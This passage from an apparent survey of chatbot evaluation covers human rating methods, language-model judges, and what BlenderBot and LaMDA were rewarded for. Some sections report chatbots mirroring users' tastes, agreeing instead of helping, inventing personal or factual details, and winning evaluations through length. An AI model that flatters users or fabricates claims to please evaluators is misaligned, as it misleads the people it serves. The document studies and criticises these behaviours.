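- Sample size: with 32 comparisons and no ties, a chatbot needs 23 wins, or 72%, for a significant result. If 60% of judges truly prefer it, that will happen only about one time in nine. Smith and colleagues had an average of 324 judgments for each ACUTE-Eval comparison.
- Tests: the comparisons used a sign test, which counts only who won. The ratings used a t-test, which also takes account of how large the differences were.
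- Reading load: comparing two of these dialogues meant reading about 60 messages and answering eight questions. In ACUTE-Eval, judges answer one question about much shorter chats.
- Chatbots: the four in this study differed in many ways at once. Smith and colleagues' pairs differed in one planned way, and side-by-side comparison happens to make one of those ways, length, especially visible.

The small number of comparisons may therefore account for much of the poor result. But evaluation budgets are limited, and rating 128 dialogues covers all six pairs in about six hours, whereas comparing 192 pairs of dialogues takes at least 14. The researchers conclude that whole-dialogue ratings may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to identify a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

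### What changes with the judges

The same three researchers (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) then compared how four groups judged the 400 dialogues in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*: the 46 students who had held the conversations, 32 paid annotators, eight students who only read the dialogues, and three chatbot developers who had not worked on any of the four systems.

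The groups often disagreed about individual dialogues. On ratings of engagingness, for instance, agreement between groups ranged from an alpha of 0.16 to 0.42. This matters less if the groups still see the same differences between chatbots. To measure that, Finch and colleagues calculated

average gap = (1/N) Σ |E₁(b, b′) − E₂(b, b′)|,

where N is the number of pairs of chatbots, and E₁ and E₂ are the differences between chatbots b and b′ according to the two groups. For ratings, they measured these differences in standard deviations. A group that gives every chatbot an extra point changes nothing, because only the differences between chatbots count.

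With ratings, the gap between groups rarely exceeded 0.2 once the developers were left out, but it was larger with pairwise comparisons. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend ratings as the more stable method. Some of that stability may come from the sample sizes, because the gap is a sum of absolute values, which grows with random error, and there were fewer comparisons than ratings. The developers, for example, compared 72 pairs of dialogues but rated 177.

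The developers stood out most, with gaps above 0.4 on many qualities. They generally rated the same chatbots further apart than other people did. Three developers are too few to represent the profession, but the result supports the researchers' advice not to use developers to learn what ordinary users think. On consistency, the annotators and the students who only read the chats gave the most similar results. Finch and colleagues suggest that people judge the more objective qualities better when they aren't personally involved in the conversation.

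Researchers also have to deal with judges who don't try. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), Ji, Graham and colleagues had each crowdworker chat with six chatbots in random order. One was deliberately bad and replied with random lines from its training data, after a program had replaced some of the words. After each chat, workers rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting," on a slider from 0 to 100.

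The researchers discarded all of a worker's ratings if that worker didn't rate the bad chatbot significantly lower than the other five. This catches people who give everything a high score. They would pass a test that only required them to recognise a good conversation. The pairwise test in ACUTE-Eval is harder to pass that way, but someone who answers it at random still has a 50% chance of passing.

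Ji and colleagues then adjusted the remaining scores with

adjusted score = (rating − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation.

Subtracting each worker's average rating removes the effect of how generous that worker is, as Kulikov and colleagues' correction was designed to do. Dividing by the worker's standard deviation also adjusts for workers who use only a narrow part of the scale.

The researchers ran the whole evaluation twice on ten chatbots. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the quality check, and in the second, 139 of 248 did. The chatbots' average scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969, even though workers chose their own topics.

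It mainly shows that the method can produce similar rankings of a varied set of chatbots when repeated. The ten chatbots included some older, weaker designs, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range, as with the correlation between SSA and human-likeness. Repeating the test with the same kind of workers also can't reveal a bias they all share, such as a liking for long replies.

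### Do sensibleness labels still separate systems?

By the early 2020s, chatbots rarely made some of the cruder mistakes. Annotators in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* found less than 1% of replies hard to interpret, although 15 to 20% conflicted with common sense and about 10% ignored the partner.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested newer models with a dataset called UPHELD. Professional writers composed conversations of about 11 turns on everyday tasks such as planning a trip or following a recipe. Each model saw a conversation up to some point and wrote the next turn. Five annotators then compared it with the human writer's turn and judged whether the content was the same, whether the style was the same, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable way to continue. The paper's totals vary, but its most detailed count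 is 30,715 judged replies.

The reasonableness question is close to the sensibleness label, though annotators could also reject a reply for being too wordy or unhelpful. Every model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, scored above 80%, and only a baseline of random replies did badly. A reply that everyone rejects still earns one point out of five, so a score of 80% means that annotators accepted about 75% of the replies. Because the scores were so similar, Subasic and colleagues treat the label as a sanity check, which can catch a broken system but hardly helps to choose between two working ones.

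In pilot tests, the researchers also asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable, but the annotators struggled to rank replies that both made sense. Pairwise comparison can't help much if people see no difference in the quality they are asked about.

UPHELD doesn't test whether models would still pass in long, free conversations, because each model adds only one turn to a human-written conversation. It also has no specificity label, so it can't show whether specificity, the other half of SSA, still separates models.

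The content and style scores did distinguish them, but they measure how closely a reply resembles one writer's answer. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o. When the researchers examined 60 of their replies, GPT-4o's tended to be wordier and less engaging. This could be a real fault in conversation, but it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was the better model overall.

Subasic and colleagues argue that a single reference is fair for practical tasks because they allow fewer good answers than small talk does. As evidence, they had GPT-4o write two replies to the same message and judge whether they were similar. It judged them similar in 93% of cases for UPHELD, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. This shows that one model tends to repeat itself on these tasks, which is weak evidence that different people would give the same answer.

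### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use language models as judges because they are faster and cheaper than hiring people. On UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues found that the best language-model judge had a correlation of 0.40 with human scores for content, while a simple measure of how close the two replies were in meaning reached 0.58. For reasonableness, no language-model judge exceeded 0.13.

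The published prompts mostly test whether two replies contain the same information, so they are a poor test of the other qualities. However, giving the models the human annotators' instructions worked no better. The correlation for reasonableness is low partly because people accept most replies, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. A judge can therefore agree with people most of the time and still have a correlation near zero.

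The judges did better when the annotators agreed more. On replies where all five annotators gave the same answer, a language model that answered yes or no matched them 93% of the time. When only two of the five agreed on the most common answer, the model matched that answer about 76% of the time. Some of the model's apparent errors are therefore due to disagreement among the annotators.

Results elsewhere range from very good to very poor. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model ratings and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable. Its test doesn't justify that conclusion, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there isn't one. The correlations were also similar across all the qualities, which could mean that both sets of ratings largely reflected one overall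 impression.

In *MindEval* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged conversations between a simulated patient and three models acting as mental-health clinicians. It agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, including on which model did better with the same patient. Ranking three systems is easier than scoring each conversation accurately, because errors on individual conversations can cancel out.

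*StoryMI* (2026), which also concerns therapeutic conversations, found that how well model scores match human scores depends on the quality being judged. The correlations were 0.33 for how deeply a dialogue explored a problem and 0.36 for whether it made progress, but close to zero for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method. The human raters agreed well with one another on adherence (a kappa of 0.79), so disagreement among the raters can't explain the near-zero correlation for that quality.

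*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar split for Claude Opus 4.5, with correlations of about 0.35 for intention and style and above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. But it used only 50 examples, so the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.35 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 0.6. This makes the difference between the qualities uncertain.

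Language models can also give scores that are too high. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, two model judges gave nearly everything close to the top score, while people's scores were lower and more varied. The models' scores agreed more with each other than with people's. Adding a second model judge may therefore increase agreement without bringing the scores closer to human opinion.

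The human scores used to test automatic judges can have serious faults. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) entered a contest to predict human scores for open-domain dialogues using models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Their prompted models achieved only modest correlations. Some scales in the training data nominally ran from 0 to 100, but most scores fell between 6 and 10. The test data used a scale from 1 to 10. The contest also ignored whether a correlation was positive or negative, so a program that ranked dialogues in reverse order would have received a perfect score.

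Agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge has assessed everything that matters, because a judge can reach a high agreement rate on some datasets without checking accuracy. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) describes a score for how much new and relevant information an assistant's answers add, whether or not that information is true. The score picked the same answer as people did 84% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with assistants, and 66% of the time on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. On MT-Bench, it did better than several language-model judges.

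A language model can reasonably replace people for sorting large numbers of dialogues or catching obvious failures. Before using one to judge a quality such as empathy, researchers need to compare its scores with human judgments of that quality on the same kind of conversation.

### Which method for which difference

| Expected difference | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length, or a habit that shows over a whole chat | ACUTE-Eval on live chats | Judges may reward whatever is most visible |
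| Replies that don't follow from what the person said | Pairwise per-turn comparison | Both systems share one conversation, which hides repetition |
| A slight difference in overall quality | Likert ratings after live chats, with all systems tested on the same days | A small sample can miss the difference |
| A particular fault, such as self-contradiction | Behaviour labels on each reply | High cost, and people may hardly care about the fault |
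| A ranking of many varied systems | Adjusted ratings, with a deliberately bad chatbot as a check | Close neighbours may stay in an uncertain order |
| Broken or nonsensical replies | Sensibleness labels | Nearly all recent systems may pass |
| Obvious failures in a very large set of dialogues | A language-model judge, checked against people | The judge may miss qualities such as empathy |

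## What the winning chatbots were rewarded for

The clearest evidence of what judges reward comes from versions of BlenderBot that Roller and colleagues built to differ in only one respect. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version, each starting with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Other crowdworkers then read these conversations side by side with either Meena's published logs or chats between Google employees, and answered the ACUTE-Eval questions.

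The table shows how often judges chose BlenderBot. All five versions have 2.7 billion parameters.

| Version of BlenderBot | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| No minimum reply length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| Trained only on Reddit | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Trained to avoid overused phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
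| Able to look things up on Wikipedia | 61% | 59% | 47% |

Roller and colleagues don't report how many judgments each figure is based on. If there were about 140, as in their self-chat tests, two figures in the same column would need to differ by about 11 points to reach significance. The effects of reply length and of the training data on engagingness are larger than that, but several of the other differences are not.

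Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *LEGOEval* to demonstrate their software for running human evaluations, and BlenderBot again beat Meena. Across 114 data points, judges preferred BlenderBot 72% of the time on engagingness and 68% on humanness. Chance could easily explain the differences from the original figures. The result is therefore repeatable with new judges, but the second study used the same two questions and the same kind of side-by-side reading, so it would share any bias they introduce.

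### A tie with which humans?

Roller and colleagues list many faults that they think their evaluation couldn't detect, and they didn't take their chatbot's 49% win rate against humans as a sign that it could converse almost as well as a person.

The result also depends on which humans took part. When the researchers replaced the Google employees' chats with conversations between crowdworkers, judges preferred BlenderBot by 56% to 44%. That lead isn't statistically significant and doesn't show that the program had overtaken people. Judges also preferred the employees' conversations to the crowdworkers', by 56% to 44% on engagingness and 59% to 41% on humanness. Roller and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the employees had more to talk about because they shared a workplace and perhaps knew each other, while the crowdworkers had no social connection.

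Two strangers paid to chat about nothing in particular may well have a dull conversation, so a chatbot can match them without being able to do most of what people do in conversation.

### Longer replies

Beam search tends to produce short replies, so Roller and colleagues tried rules that set a minimum length. They had judges compare self-chats from the same network with and without each rule.

| Minimum length | Wins against no minimum |
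|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

The network stayed the same, so these wins are good evidence that the rule itself made judges prefer the replies. In chats with people, a 20-token minimum also turned the tie with Meena into a clear win and raised BlenderBot's win rate against humans from 21% to 49%.

The minimum-length rule also changed which kind of chatbot looked best. In self-chats without a minimum length, a small version of BlenderBot lost by 67% to 33% to a program that picked replies from a stored collection. In chats with people, with a minimum of 20 tokens per reply, it beat that program by 71% to 29%. The move from self-chat to live chat may account for some of this reversal, but comparing two designs can mislead when one happens to write shorter replies.

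Judges were arguably right to prefer the longer replies. Without the 20-token minimum, BlenderBot averaged 9.5 tokens per reply, about half the 18.0 that people used when talking to each other. With the minimum, it averaged 21.3, which is close to a normal human length. A program that has to keep writing may also add something worth answering.

People wrote longer messages to the version that wrote longer replies, averaging 16.3 tokens per message compared with 11.3 for the version without the rule. Dinan and colleagues similarly found that people in ConvAI2 tended to write longer messages to the chatbots they rated more highly. Roller and colleagues read longer messages as a sign of engagement, since typing takes effort, but people may also match the length of the messages they receive out of politeness.

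The 40-token result is harder to explain as a preference for normal conversation. Replies of at least 40 tokens are more than twice as long as the average human message, yet they did as well against the unrestricted version as replies of at least 20. These comparisons show no penalty for length at 40 tokens, although Roller and colleagues plausibly write that a chatbot whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not listen. *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of language models as partners for small talk, also lists brevity among the recognised criteria for a good reply.

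The experiment doesn't show whether judges liked the added information or the added length. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare short and long replies that contain the same information. The 2022 comparison of reply lengths had the same limitation.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker still. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) examines how reply length related to users' ratings of an Alexa Prize chatbot, but different parts of that program wrote replies of different lengths. The part that handled offensive users, for instance, wrote short replies and was associated with lower ratings. A link between length and ratings could therefore reflect which part replied rather than a preference for longer replies.

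### Friendly questions and shared hobbies

BlenderBot's further training on smaller sets of conversations also made a large difference. The version without this training won only 53% of its comparisons with Meena on engagingness, while the best version won 75%.

This experiment shows that judges liked how the extra conversations changed BlenderBot, which asked more about its partner, showed more sympathy and wrote less like someone in an online group discussion. Because these changes came together, the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

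Roller and colleagues counted the three-word phrases that BlenderBot used most often in its 100 conversations with crowdworkers, then counted the same phrases in an equal number of human messages.

| Phrase | BlenderBot | BlenderBot trained to avoid overused phrases | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have" | 110 | 60 | 6 |
| "you have any" | 82 | 46 | 2 |
| "do you like" | 44 | 33 | 6 |
| "lot of fun" | 39 | 18 | 0 |
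| "That sounds like" | 36 | 37 | 0 |
| "have any hobbies" | 34 | 22 | 0 |

Most of these phrases belong to friendly questions or reactions. See and colleagues had already shown by experiment that people liked a chatbot that asked far more questions than humans do. The counts show that BlenderBot also asked many questions, but not that this helped it win comparisons, because Roller and colleagues never varied the number of questions alone.

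BlenderBot also tended to agree with its partner and to claim the same tastes and circumstances. If someone mentioned having a dog, it would often say that it had one too and loved walking it. It also said it liked the same bands. Roller and colleagues found this mirroring in conversations they had picked out as failures, in ones they had picked out as successes, and in Meena's logs.

They suggest that such agreement can be engaging and that their evaluation was unlikely to penalise it. Both suggestions are conjectures, because they didn't compare versions that agreed more or less often. The second is easy to believe, though, because a judge in ACUTE-Eval sees only one conversation from each chatbot. Two strangers can both own dogs, so nothing looks wrong within a single chat. A judge would have to read several to notice that the chatbot claims to have a dog, a cat or no pets depending on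 its partner.

Roller and colleagues gave BlenderBot a two-sentence persona before each conversation. This could have given it tastes of its own, but it couldn't cover every question a partner might ask. In self-chat, judges slightly preferred the version with a persona, but the difference wasn't significant. Judges weren't asked whether the chatbot kept to its character, a question the researchers propose adding.

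A chatbot can also agree with a user instead of helping. When a tester working with Doğruöz and Skantze asked BlenderBot to do some grocery shopping as a favour, it replied that grocery shopping was one of its favourite things to do. It then offered to take the tester to the shop to choose the groceries, although the tester had explained that they were asking because they had no time to go.

### Why overused phrases cost so little

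Roller and colleagues tried to break BlenderBot's habit of repeating stock phrases with a method called unlikelihood training. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that a person actually wrote. The added step lowers the probability of tokens from phrases that the model has been using more often than people do. For each token, the quantity that training tries to reduce becomes

loss = −log p(w) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)),

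where w is the token in the human reply, the sum runs over the tokens c to discourage, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for a token is close to zero when the model gives it a low probability and grows steeply as that probability approaches 1. The researchers set α to 0.25.

The training roughly halved the use of "Do you have" to 60, which is still ten times the human figure. Judges barely rewarded the change. In self-chat, they preferred the new version by 54% to 46%, which isn't significant. Its win rate on engagingness was 48% against humans, compared with 49% for the ordinary version, and 64% against Meena, compared with 75%.

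The version with fewer stock phrases won 70% of its comparisons with Meena on humanness, the highest figure for any version, while the ordinary version won 65%. The five-point gap could easily be due to chance, though it makes sense that using fewer stock phrases would make a speaker sound more human.

The counts support Roller and colleagues' view that judges saw too little of BlenderBot to tire of its stock phrases. BlenderBot used "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, or about once per conversation. "Do you have any hobbies?" is a good question the first time someone hears it, and most judges would have seen it only once. People who talk to BlenderBot every day would tire of it, but the evaluation did not include them.

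Dinan and colleagues also found no clear relationship in ConvAI2 between their measures of repetition and people's ratings. This is compatible with the large benefit See and colleagues got from reducing repetition, because See and colleagues controlled repetition within a single conversation, where a partner can notice it, and held the rest of the system fixed. The ConvAI2 chatbots differed in many other ways.

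### Knowledge that nobody asked for

The version of BlenderBot with access to Wikipedia first checked whether a message called for outside knowledge. If so, it searched for relevant passages, picked one sentence and used it to write the reply. This sometimes corrected serious mistakes. The ordinary BlenderBot described Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, as an Italian football player, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. The version with Wikipedia identified both correctly.

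Judges did not find the chatbot more engaging when it drew on added knowledge. That version won 61% of its engagingness comparisons with Meena, 14 points below the ordinary version, though the gap between the two versions was only two points in comparisons with humans. Roller and colleagues suggest that the conversations rarely needed deeper knowledge, which would be a fault in the test, and that the program sometimes used knowledge unnecessarily or incorrectly, which would be a fault in the chatbot. They didn't measure how much each contributed.

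The earlier Wizard of Wikipedia comparisons make the first explanation more credible, because access to Wikipedia helped some chatbots when they had to play the expert. Those comparisons used different chatbots, so they aren't a controlled test of the setting, but they show that judges can reward knowledge when the conversation requires it.

Judges mostly didn't penalise factual mistakes, for a similar reason. Roller and colleagues say it was easy to lead BlenderBot into errors, yet they found relatively few in its chats with crowdworkers. People who have just said "Hi!" to a stranger tend to ask about pets and hobbies, and a judge can't check whether a chatbot's claim to have a dog is true. BlenderBot also often changed the subject before a topic became difficult. The researchers suspect that it learned this from the PersonaChat-style conversations it was trained on, where speakers do the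 same. When it did invent a fact, the judge had to recognise the mistake without help, which is also why SSA can reward a confident guess.

In later evaluations, judges assessed accuracy directly. In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), which uses BlenderBot as a baseline, crowdworkers marked whether each reply was consistent, knowledgeable, factually correct and engaging. This at least prompts judges to consider accuracy, though they may still miss a plausible error.

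Complaints from the public are an even weaker check. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that when Facebook put a successor online, people flagged 1.1% of the larger model's replies as nonsensical or incorrect and clicked "like" on only 4%. Most replies got no feedback, so the low rate of complaints doesn't mean the unflagged replies were accurate.

### Forgetting the start of the conversation

BlenderBot could use at most the last 128 tokens of a conversation. Its own replies averaged about 21 tokens and its partners' messages about 16, so this covered roughly seven messages. By the end of a 14-turn chat, it could typically no longer use the first half. It kept no information from earlier conversations.

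BlenderBot still tied with humans on engagingness. Small talk rarely requires anyone to recall what was said ten messages ago, and strangers have no earlier conversation to refer to. BlenderBot sometimes seemed forgetful, for instance when it asked what pets someone had after hearing about their dog. Roller and colleagues saw this relatively rarely, and they point out that it could happen even when the mention of the dog was still in the text the model could read, because the model failed to connect the two facts.

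Roller and colleagues expected longer conversations to expose more faults, so they collected 100 chats of 28 turns. Judges compared the second halves of these with the ordinary 14-turn chats and showed no significant preference. Quality may not have fallen, but judges who read only the second half couldn't tell when the chatbot contradicted something from the first half or repeated a question asked there. Roller and colleagues concluded that the chats would need to be longer still, or that judges would have to read each one in full, though reading two very long conversations is a lot to ask of a crowdworker.

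### The reasons judges gave

In *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020) extended BlenderBot so that it could also discuss pictures. They compared this version with Meena and DialoGPT in ordinary text conversations, asking judges the usual engagingness question and having them tick one or more reasons for their choice.

Multi-Modal BlenderBot beat Meena by 63% to 37%. The table shows how often judges gave each reason when they chose a particular chatbot. Its first column of figures combines all the cases where judges chose Multi-Modal BlenderBot, whichever chatbot it was up against.

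| Reason | Multi-Modal BlenderBot | Meena | DialoGPT | DialoGPT with a 20-token minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more sense | 47% | 43% | 38% | 47% |
| More on-topic | 37% | 32% | 33% | 43% |
| More detailed, less vague | 35% | 34% | 17% | 34% |
| Better listener, more inquisitive | 34% | 29% | 17% | 25% |
| More knowledgeable | 33% | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Better English | 32% | 37% | 53% | 46% |
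| More entertaining, witty or thoughtful | 17% | 20% | 14% | 21% |
| Repeats itself less | 13% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| Contradicts itself less | 8% | 11% | 9% | 14% |

Judges most often chose Multi-Modal BlenderBot because it made sense, which suggests that sensibleness, the first of the SSA questions, matters to engagingness too. Few judges mentioned contradictions, perhaps because they didn't care about them or because short chats contained few. In live conversations with the ordinary BlenderBot, people marked 3.4% of its replies as contradictory.

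The reasons judges gave don't explain why Multi-Modal BlenderBot won, because those who preferred Meena gave similar reasons in similar proportions, including greater detail. Judges may choose for reasons that vary from case to case, or choose first and then tick whatever reason seems respectable. The list also had no option for friendliness, agreement or shared interests. A judge who liked a chatbot because it said it also had a dog could report that only under "other", which hardly anyone used.

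The two DialoGPT columns are more informative because the model was the same and only the minimum length changed. Longer replies raised its win rate against Multi-Modal BlenderBot from 17% to 29%. Among judges who chose DialoGPT, the share who called it more detailed rose from 17% to 34%, though few judges chose it, so these shares are rough. Some of the benefit of length may come from real detail, or at least from what judges see as detail.

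### In defence of engagingness

Roller and colleagues chose engagingness as a main measure because they wanted to know whether people would be interested in talking to their chatbot, and they asked judges almost exactly that, so it would be unfair to treat these results as a series of tricks that fooled the judges. SSA, by comparison, relies on researchers' views about which properties make a good reply. If people would rather talk to someone who asks about their hobbies than to someone who corrects them about electronic musicians, an evaluation of small talk ought to reflect that.

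People who chatted with BlenderBot liked it too. In 50 conversations that Shuster and colleagues collected, they rated it 4.7 out of 5 on average for engagingness and marked 91% of its replies as having no faults. But the only faults they could mark were contradiction, poor English, repetition, irrelevance and nonsense, so they could not mark a reply just for being false.

The harder problem is that judges have to predict a long conversation from a short one. Roller and colleagues themselves expected BlenderBot to become repetitive and dull over days or weeks. If they were right, many judges answered honestly but had no way of knowing the correct answer.

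### How open were these conversations?

In most of these explanations, the speakers are strangers who talk without a purpose and stop after a few minutes. These conditions help explain why nearly all the Meena chats that Doğruöz and Skantze sorted were small talk, as were nearly all the human ones. The list of "speech events", or kinds of conversation, they used comes from diaries kept by 48 university students. It also includes breaking bad news, persuading someone and making up after a quarrel.

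Doğruöz and Skantze think mistakes matter unusually little in small talk. People change the subject often and let odd remarks pass to avoid being rude, so a chatbot can do well without following a topic for long.

In one study, a tester held 16 kinds of conversation with BlenderBot and then with a person. Five judges read each pair of chats and gave scores from −3 (definitely preferring BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely preferring the human). When asked "Which chatbot would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", they preferred the human on average in every kind of conversation except persuasion, where the average score was exactly zero. Judges said that BlenderBot's chats were less coherent and changed topic abruptly. Its replies were longer than the person's, at 16.4 words compared with 11.6, so length wasn't enough to win here.

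The transcripts show that BlenderBot's friendly questions, which would help in small talk, interrupted conversations that had a purpose. When the tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars, BlenderBot called this a good idea, then asked about hobbies and later about pets. When the tester offered to teach it a recipe for lentil soup, it said it loved soup, repeatedly asked for the tester's favourite recipe and finally said it didn't want one.

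Doğruöz and Skantze conclude that BlenderBot performs much worse outside small talk. Their examples are persuasive, but their scores don't establish the contrast. Judges preferred the human by an average of 1.8 points in small talk and about 1.9 points in the other 15 kinds of conversation. Something other than the kind of conversation must therefore explain much of the difference from the 49% that Roller and colleagues reported. Each kind of conversation had only one pair of chats, and the tester knew which partner was the program. The human partner was also told to be cooperative, and so may have been better company than a typical stranger.

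*The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) develops the argument about the setting. People usually start a conversation with some common ground, which is knowledge each can assume the other shares, including why they are talking. A travel agent and a customer can be brief because both know what the conversation is for. Telling people to "just chat about anything" removes that common ground. The paradox is that removing every restriction makes conversations less varied, because variety comes from particular people talking in particular situations.

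The training data was similarly limited. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) notes that "getting to know someone" is the most common speech event in datasets built around personas. BlenderBot was trained on such a dataset and then tested in chats with strangers who said "Hi!", so its evaluation covered the same kind of conversation as its training.

Skantze and Doğruöz propose giving both speakers a described situation and a reason to talk, then reporting how well the chatbot handles each kind of conversation. Memory and coherence would then matter more than they do in small talk. They acknowledge that crowdworkers would have little stake in the situation they were acting out. Someone pretending to need groceries may be more patient with a useless answer than someone who actually needs them.

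## Turning judgments into training signals

BlenderBot's developers used human judgments mainly to compare versions they had already trained. Developers can also train a program, called a reward model, to predict what judges will think of a reply. It takes a conversation and a proposed reply, and gives the reply a score. A chatbot can then write several replies and send the one with the highest score, or developers can use the scores to train the chatbot itself.

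Google trained a chatbot using an extended version of Meena's two labels, sensibleness and specificity. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their assistants on people's choices between replies. This method closely resembles ACUTE-Eval, but its documented origins are in work on simulated robots, video games and text summaries.

### Meena's labels become training data

LaMDA, Google's successor to Meena, had up to 137 billion parameters and learned from nearly 40 times as many words as Meena did. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) say in *LaMDA* that the sensibleness and specificity labels from Meena's evaluation inspired their approach, and they tested LaMDA on the same 1,477 contexts.

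As chatbots improved, researchers found that the labels "sensible" and "specific" were not enough. Someone who asks how to throw a ball could be told to pick it up and then throw it, which is both sensible and specific, but an explanation of how to hold the ball and swing the arm would be more satisfying. The researchers added a third label, "interesting", for replies that were likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that were unexpected, witty or insightful. A reply had to be sensible to be labelled specific, and specific to be labelled interesting.

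Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other crowdworkers labelled each reply. Thoppilan and colleagues report a total of 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller figure may count only LaMDA's turns. If so, judges gave about 305,000 answers to the sensibleness question alone.

For safety, workers held another 8,000 conversations, totaling 48,000 turns, and some tried to provoke bad replies. Three judges then checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias.

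Another 4,000 conversations, with 40,000 turns, covered groundedness, the share of factual claims that a known source supports. Workers looked up LaMDA's claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found, so that LaMDA could learn to search before answering. This went further than asking judges to use common sense, but it exempted claims about the chatbot's made-up life, such as "I baked three cakes last week", and would also have exempted Meena's trip to Fiji and BlenderBot's dog.

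### Ranking LaMDA's replies

The same network wrote LaMDA's replies and judged them. In training, it read a context, a reply and the name of a quality, and learned to predict the rating that people had given. In conversation, it wrote several candidate replies, discarded any whose predicted safety was too low, and ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability that judges would apply the label. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight of 3 because it worked well in practice.

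Suppose someone asks how to throw a ball and the network produces four candidates. The probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure." | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| Pick it up, then throw it | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 3.71 |
| How to hold the ball and swing the arm | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 4.03 |
| Throw it at a passing car | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4.15, but removed as unsafe |

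The third candidate scores 3 × 0.90 + 0.88 + 0.45 = 4.03. It outscores the other safe candidates even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

The weights make this ranking more cautious than SSA. Under SSA, a detailed reply is the better bet if it makes sense more than half as often as a vague one. Under LaMDA's formula, a vague reply that makes sense with probability v scores 3v, while a detailed one that makes sense with probability q, and is then sure to be specific, scores 4q. The detailed reply therefore wins only if

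q > ¾v.

In the earlier example about Fiji, the remark about diving scored higher on SSA than "Lots of things". LaMDA's formula reverses that order, giving the vague reply 2.85 and the remark 2.40. The remark would score higher, at 3.00, only if people were also sure to find it interesting whenever it made sense.

Google also used the predicted labels to change how LaMDA wrote. The network scored 2.5 million turns from LaMDA's original training data, and Google then trained LaMDA on the 800,000 that were rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting.

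The next table gives results for the largest model. The middle column is for the version trained on the quality and safety labels but not yet trained to look things up.

| Percentage of replies | Before fine-tuning | Quality and safety training | Full LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
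| Grounded (of replies with factual claims) | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informative (supported claims, of all replies) | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Specificity rose the most, and fine-tuning on labels could even make up for a model's smaller size. The smallest fine-tuned LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, gave specific responses 74.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

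LaMDA's factual claims were more often supported, but the gain in groundedness overstates the improvement because more of its replies made such claims. Dividing the informative percentage by the grounded one shows that the share of replies with any factual claim rose from about 71% to 85%. The share of all replies with an unsupported claim fell from about 30% to 23%.

People, not LaMDA, judged these replies, but they used the same labels that LaMDA had trained on, so the results mainly show that training on a quality can increase it. They can't show that the labels captured everything people want from a conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues saw LaMDA repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end a conversation too soon, and make up details about the user. Such habits are unlikely to appear in tests with contexts of up to three turns.

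LaMDA also differs from BlenderBot in its aim. Thoppilan and colleagues compare LaMDA's training for interestingness to BlenderBot's fine-tuning, but say they treated interesting replies as a separate goal from keeping the user talking.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Paid judges are expensive and may not want what ordinary users want. So when Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in 2022, it let users mark any message with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down opened a menu of complaints, and the chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

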